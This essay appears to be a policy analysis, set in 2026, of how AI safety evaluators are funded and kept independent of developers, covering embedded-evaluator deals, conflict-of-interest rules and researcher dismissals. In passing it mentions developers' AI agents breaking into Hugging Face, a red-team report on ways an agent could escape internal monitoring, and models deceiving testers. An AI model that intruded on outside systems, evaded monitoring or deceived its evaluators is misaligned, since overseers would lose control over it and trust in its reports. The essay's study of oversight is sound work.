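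Gujarat's software offers a simpler protection. If a computer draws the name at random, a friendly board member can't steer a developer towards a lenient evaluator. But the board still decides which evaluators are in the draw. In the earlier example of ten honest evaluators, a random draw would produce a critical report 40% of the time. If the board set accreditation rules that excluded two of the four critical evaluators, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of staff, the figure would fall to 25%, even though each draw was still random.

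The accreditation rules therefore need as much protection as the draw. The board could publish its reasons for every refusal and let rejected evaluators appeal to people whom neither the board nor the developers appointed. It could also publish how often each evaluator reaches a critical conclusion, as long as it didn't reward evaluators for being close to the average.

### Would insurers be stricter?

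Some lawmakers want private organisations to certify developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several such plans, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Under most of these plans, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay for the mistake.

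Suppose a verifier charges $2 million to certify a model, and an insurer covers the developer for claims of up to $1 billion. If both miss a flaw that raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 1% to 3%, the insurer's expected cost rises by $20 million a year. The verifier has already received its fee and loses only some reputation. The developer can still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer will lose money if it underestimates the risk.

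Insurers may have more reason than their customers to invest in safety. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but isn't paid for it, whereas a company that insures most of the street saves on several claims. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that helped all of them.

Insurers would first have to know what they were insuring, which is difficult. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which deals mainly with businesses that use AI, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to charge for the risk but did little to reduce it and never developed good ways to verify their customers'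 security.

Insurance also works badly for the worst disasters. If cover is limited to $1 billion, a catastrophe that caused $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer no more than an accident that caused $1 billion. The insurer would have no extra financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, though catastrophes are the main reason many people want AI overseers. Where the law doesn't clearly make developers liable for harm, the insurer might not have to pay even the first $1 billion.

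A pooled fund could make insurance work better by giving insurers information they lack. The fund would choose the evaluator, and insurers would receive the report before deciding what to charge. A developer with a poor report would pay more, without anyone having to ban its model. The fund should not let insurers choose the evaluator, because an insurer competing for a developer's business might prefer a reassuring report.

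### Paying through taxes

Governments can fund oversight entirely from taxes. The UK's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year from taxpayers, so no developer can reduce its budget by leaving a fund. That is a tiny share of British government spending, so ministers would save very little by cutting it, and any cut would probably be made for political reasons.

Ministers also set the institute's priorities. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Concentrating on cyberattacks and weapons is a defensible choice for a security body. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The government was therefore seeking help from a company whose models the institute tests, and a report that embarrassed the company could also have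 embarrassed the minister. There is no sign that either decision softened any of the institute's findings.

A developer can put pressure on such a government without mentioning the institute, by offering to build a data centre or threatening to build it elsewhere. Outsiders can at least observe political pressure more easily than a private decision not to renew a contract, since legislators can question ministers and budgets are public. Political pressure can also push towards stricter oversight after an accident, when voters are angry.

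Some developers would accept a much stronger public body than the British one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release from its first day. The British institute has no such power and still tests unreleased models largely with developers' consent.

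## Pressures that secure funding leaves in place

An evaluator with a permanent endowment would have much the same problem as the British institute. It could pay its staff for decades and still need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, read an incident report or interview an engineer. Its staff would still have friends and spouses at the developers, and most of them could earn far more by working there.

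### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In an essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

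Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank can't remove its examiners because the law requires them to be there, whereas AI evaluators need the company's permission. Gyges argues that METR's staff will know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work at the company, using its equipment and with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed Japanese account of the terms, lists the main exceptions: customers' data, legally privileged material and the internal design of the models. Anthropic argues that evaluators who also work for its rivals might leak a design by accident, and that the design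 seldom matters for judging risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval. The six must keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and must approve what it publishes. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR is at the top level, with employee-like access and about the same publication rights as a middle-level evaluator. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the categories, and METR may tell readers what access it had.

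Anthropic can't suppress METR's conclusions under these terms, but it can remove evidence for them. The categories still improve on the terms of METR's November assessment, which let the company remove any non-public information.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In October it reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let the company veto the whole review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards. After reading the private version of the report, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*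 (2026) then called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

These are real criticisms, and METR made them while Anthropic could still have refused it further access. They don't rule out smaller acts of caution, such as deciding not to press a question.

Anthropic's evaluators also show that an evaluator can forgo a company's fees and still depend on it for access. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR takes no fee. This makes METR much more financially independent than Accenture, but both would lose their access if Anthropic ended the programme. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and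 independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The terms differ, and the evaluators have published a good deal about them, notably in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

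| Arrangement | Who grants access | How it can end | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, at about the level of its own risk team | Anthropic takes part voluntarily and could stop | METR, but Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also rules on each request for more | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Transluce, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |
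| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | After four months | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI selects the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A trust that owned an evaluator's shares could also refuse such an offer, but the evaluator would still need OpenAI's permission to see the next training run.

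The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report, but not the public. That makes its right to complain directly to the committee valuable. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

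Apollo's terms make it hard to use what employees say. Apollo can investigate a problem that an engineer mentions over lunch, but it may publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

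Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which is much narrower than what Altman promised in September.

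Even so, the November terms are better than those METR had a few months earlier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

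### When Disney shut out the *Los Angeles Times*

Companies have long punished newspapers in ways that don't touch their revenue. In September 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* published an investigation into Disney's business dealings with the city of Anaheim, home of Disneyland. Disney thought the articles were unfair and stopped inviting the paper's critics to early screenings of its films. The paper told its readers about this in early November. Within days, four associations of film critics barred Disney's films from their annual awards, and the *New York Times* said its critics would skip Disney's early screenings. Disney then lifted its ban on the *Los Angeles Times* critics.

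The *Los Angeles Times* had less to fear from exclusion than an evaluator would. Its critics could buy tickets on opening day and publish their reviews a little late, but an evaluator excluded by a developer can't buy access to an unreleased model. The paper also had allies that Disney needed. AI evaluators could try something similar by agreeing in advance not to replace any evaluator that a developer had excluded over a finding. Such a pact would be fragile, since a smaller evaluator might want the work, and the developer could claim to have ended the contract for another reason.

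So far developers have not reacted to criticism as Disney did, at least in public. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described several ways for an AI agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring. A month later OpenAI included METR among its four assessors and agreed in principle to another test of the monitoring. But developers were under heavy public pressure that autumn, and refusing access would have looked terrible, so evaluators face a greater risk of losing access when that pressure eases.

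### Job offers, marriages and shared offices

Bak-Coleman points out, citing METR's own disclosures, that an evaluator involved in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Nothing suggests that this person softened the assessment, but the conflict of interest is obvious. A trustee can guarantee the evaluator's present salary but cannot match what Anthropic might pay.

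People also go from working for AI companies to studying them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report there that covered OpenAI, among other developers. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the persuasiveness of its models and later co-wrote Transluce's mental health study, which covered GPT-4o. Former staff may be harsher or gentler on an old employer than a stranger would be, and they know where to look for problems. Readers can weigh this possible bias only if they know about the earlier work.

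Some of these pressures come from personal ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That answers the simplest version of the worry, but board appointments usually take some time to arrange, so discussions may have begun before the investigation ended. Gyges notes that Holden Karnofsky, once chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR itself says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

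AI companies and safety officials reply, correctly, that the field has always been small and close-knit. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and a rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer might leave almost nobody. But a shortage of people is a better reason to give recent employees a limited role, as Brundage and colleagues propose, than to leave conflicts undisclosed. The shortage argument also weakens as the field grows.

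### AEF-1 and the Forum's letter

Evaluators have tried to write rules for themselves. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early users of the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1. Under the standard, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2), and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4). For each assessment, evaluators also fill in a checklist that covers particular conflicts, including whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator and whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

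The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed, goes further because it is addressed to developers. It sets out five conditions, and Transluce's pilot with OpenAI is a test of how far a developer has accepted them.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts; developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them or pay for results | Mostly met: Transluce writes the report and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing |
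| Developers embed several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree | Four evaluators, each with a different task |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, restricted to a few critical interests, and can speak freely to the board | Direct contact with the safety committee, but redactions can cover any non-public information |
| Developers don't retaliate, including through lawsuits, and funding continues after unflattering findings | OpenAI can't cut Transluce's income, but helps decide whether a second assessment happens |
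| Access matches that of senior staff who assess risk, with candid one-to-one conversations | Not met, by Transluce's own description |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the conditions about money and furthest from those about access and evidence. The fourth condition is the hardest to put into a contract because retaliation can be hard to identify. Suing an evaluator is plainly retaliation, but a developer could also retaliate by letting a six-week pilot lapse and blaming its timetable.

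### Bak-Coleman's objections to the standard

In December 2026 Bak-Coleman published a list of loopholes in AEF-1. It opens with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from the developer's investor, and receives a job offer from the developer during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these.

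The wording supports the objection about recent employment. Someone who resigned last week does not "simultaneously" work for the developer, and neither does someone with an unsigned job contract. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks scientists to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could still cover both cases, and METR did disclose the job talks at Anthropic. But the evaluator decides what is relevant, and METR's completed checklist did not include Cunningham's previous job. The Forum could close this gap by asking about job talks and about employment within a set period.

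Stakes held by competitors are a harder case. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars control only by the developer under evaluation, so a rival could in principle control the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire, so Bak-Coleman is right that the standard permits the arrangement. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote.

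Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with the hope of future access. That seems correct, and rewriting the checklist wouldn't help much. Every evaluator hopes to return, so readers learn nothing when one discloses it. Only the developer or a legislature can end the developer's power to exclude evaluators.

The last objection is correct about the specific provisions, which cover control of the evaluator, its staff's jobs and other companies' shares in it, but not donors' stakes in AI companies. Those stakes would count as a relevant conflict only if the evaluator decided they did.

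### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Overseers employed by a developer have the least protection. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on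 safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth, and the two partly overlap, since a researcher could pass METR something useful for safety and break a confidentiality rule in the same message. Developers have good reasons for such rules, because a leaked method could help a rival or a criminal. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as evidence against letting the industry supervise itself. That argument holds even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because no outside body had to agree that the researchers deserved to lose their jobs.

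METR was financially secure throughout, but this did not protect the people it had been talking to. The dismissals may also have weakened METR itself, because an embedded evaluator learns a great deal from employees who volunteer information. Von Arx describes them as the people who tell evaluators what they are missing. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR will probably be more careful. The approved lists that OpenAI introduced in November could help a little, because employees on them know that the conversation is authorised, but they don't help an employee who has bad news and isn't on a list.

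### Access that a developer can't withdraw

A law could require developers to admit accredited evaluators, as banks must admit examiners, and make obstruction an offence. Until such a law exists, a contract can provide some of the same protection. It could run for three years, list the systems and records the evaluator may use, and allow the developer to end it early only for a stated breach that an arbitrator confirms. Transluce's pilot has a good procedure for disputes, but OpenAI still decides each request for more access. A better contract might treat a request as granted unless the developer refused in writing within five working days, and let the evaluator publish any refusal.

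An exit clause can also distort reports that cover several companies. Any developer participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through, though none of the four did. If one had, the finished report would have covered only the developers that were comfortable with it. The contract could at least let the evaluator name any company that withdrew and say when.

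### A right to publish evidence

Evaluators need to publish their reasons as well as their verdicts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgments, because the science of losing control of AI is too young to have much settled method to audit against. If METR and Anthropic interpret the same redacted evidence differently, other researchers can't help settle the disagreement.

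A contract could limit redactions to the interests listed in the Forum's letter and give the final decision to someone outside the developer. A retired judge with a technical adviser could make that decision in private for both sides. At Anthropic, the company decides whether a passage falls into a protected category.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, and researchers who find security holes in ordinary software commonly give the maker 90 days. With a similar fixed limit, the developer could delay a damaging report but could not withhold it indefinitely by continuing to work on the problem.

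### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Finance has rules for people who move between a company and its overseers. Senior American bank examiners must generally wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. OpenAI's agreements have somewhat similar rules, since *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

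In a small field, the scope of the ban matters more than its length. Suppose an evaluator with 40 staff hires one person a year from each of five developers, and all of them stay.

| Length of ban | Staff who can't evaluate any developer, under a general ban | Staff who can't evaluate a given developer, if the ban covers only their old employer |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 1 |
| Two years | 10 | 2 |
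| Four years | 20 | 4 |

A two-year ban on former developer employees assessing any developer would sideline a quarter of the staff, but limiting the ban to their former employers would remove only two people from each assessment. The limited ban would not cover someone who still holds shares in a former employer and now assesses its main rival, so the evaluator would also need to ask about shares. Anyone who begins job talks with a developer could leave the assessment that day, and the developer could promise not to recruit from the team until a year after its report.

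Rotating overseers helps guard against the friendships they form with a developer's staff during the work. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, though the firm may stay. An embedded team of six could replace two members every year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years and four people always knew the developer's systems well.

### Protection for people who report

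California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who handle the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. As signed, it protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern to one may have less protection than a researcher who takes it to a government lawyer, even one without technical staff.

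Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators to the list, provided that the evaluators had a secure way to receive confidential material. They could also protect embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's offices but are not its employees. Even then, a dismissed researcher might spend years in court while the disputed model went on sale. A quicker safeguard would be to require developers to get an independent panel's consent before dismissing safety staff for contact with an evaluator. The panel could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems during its review, which would protect the company's secrets without prejudging the dispute.
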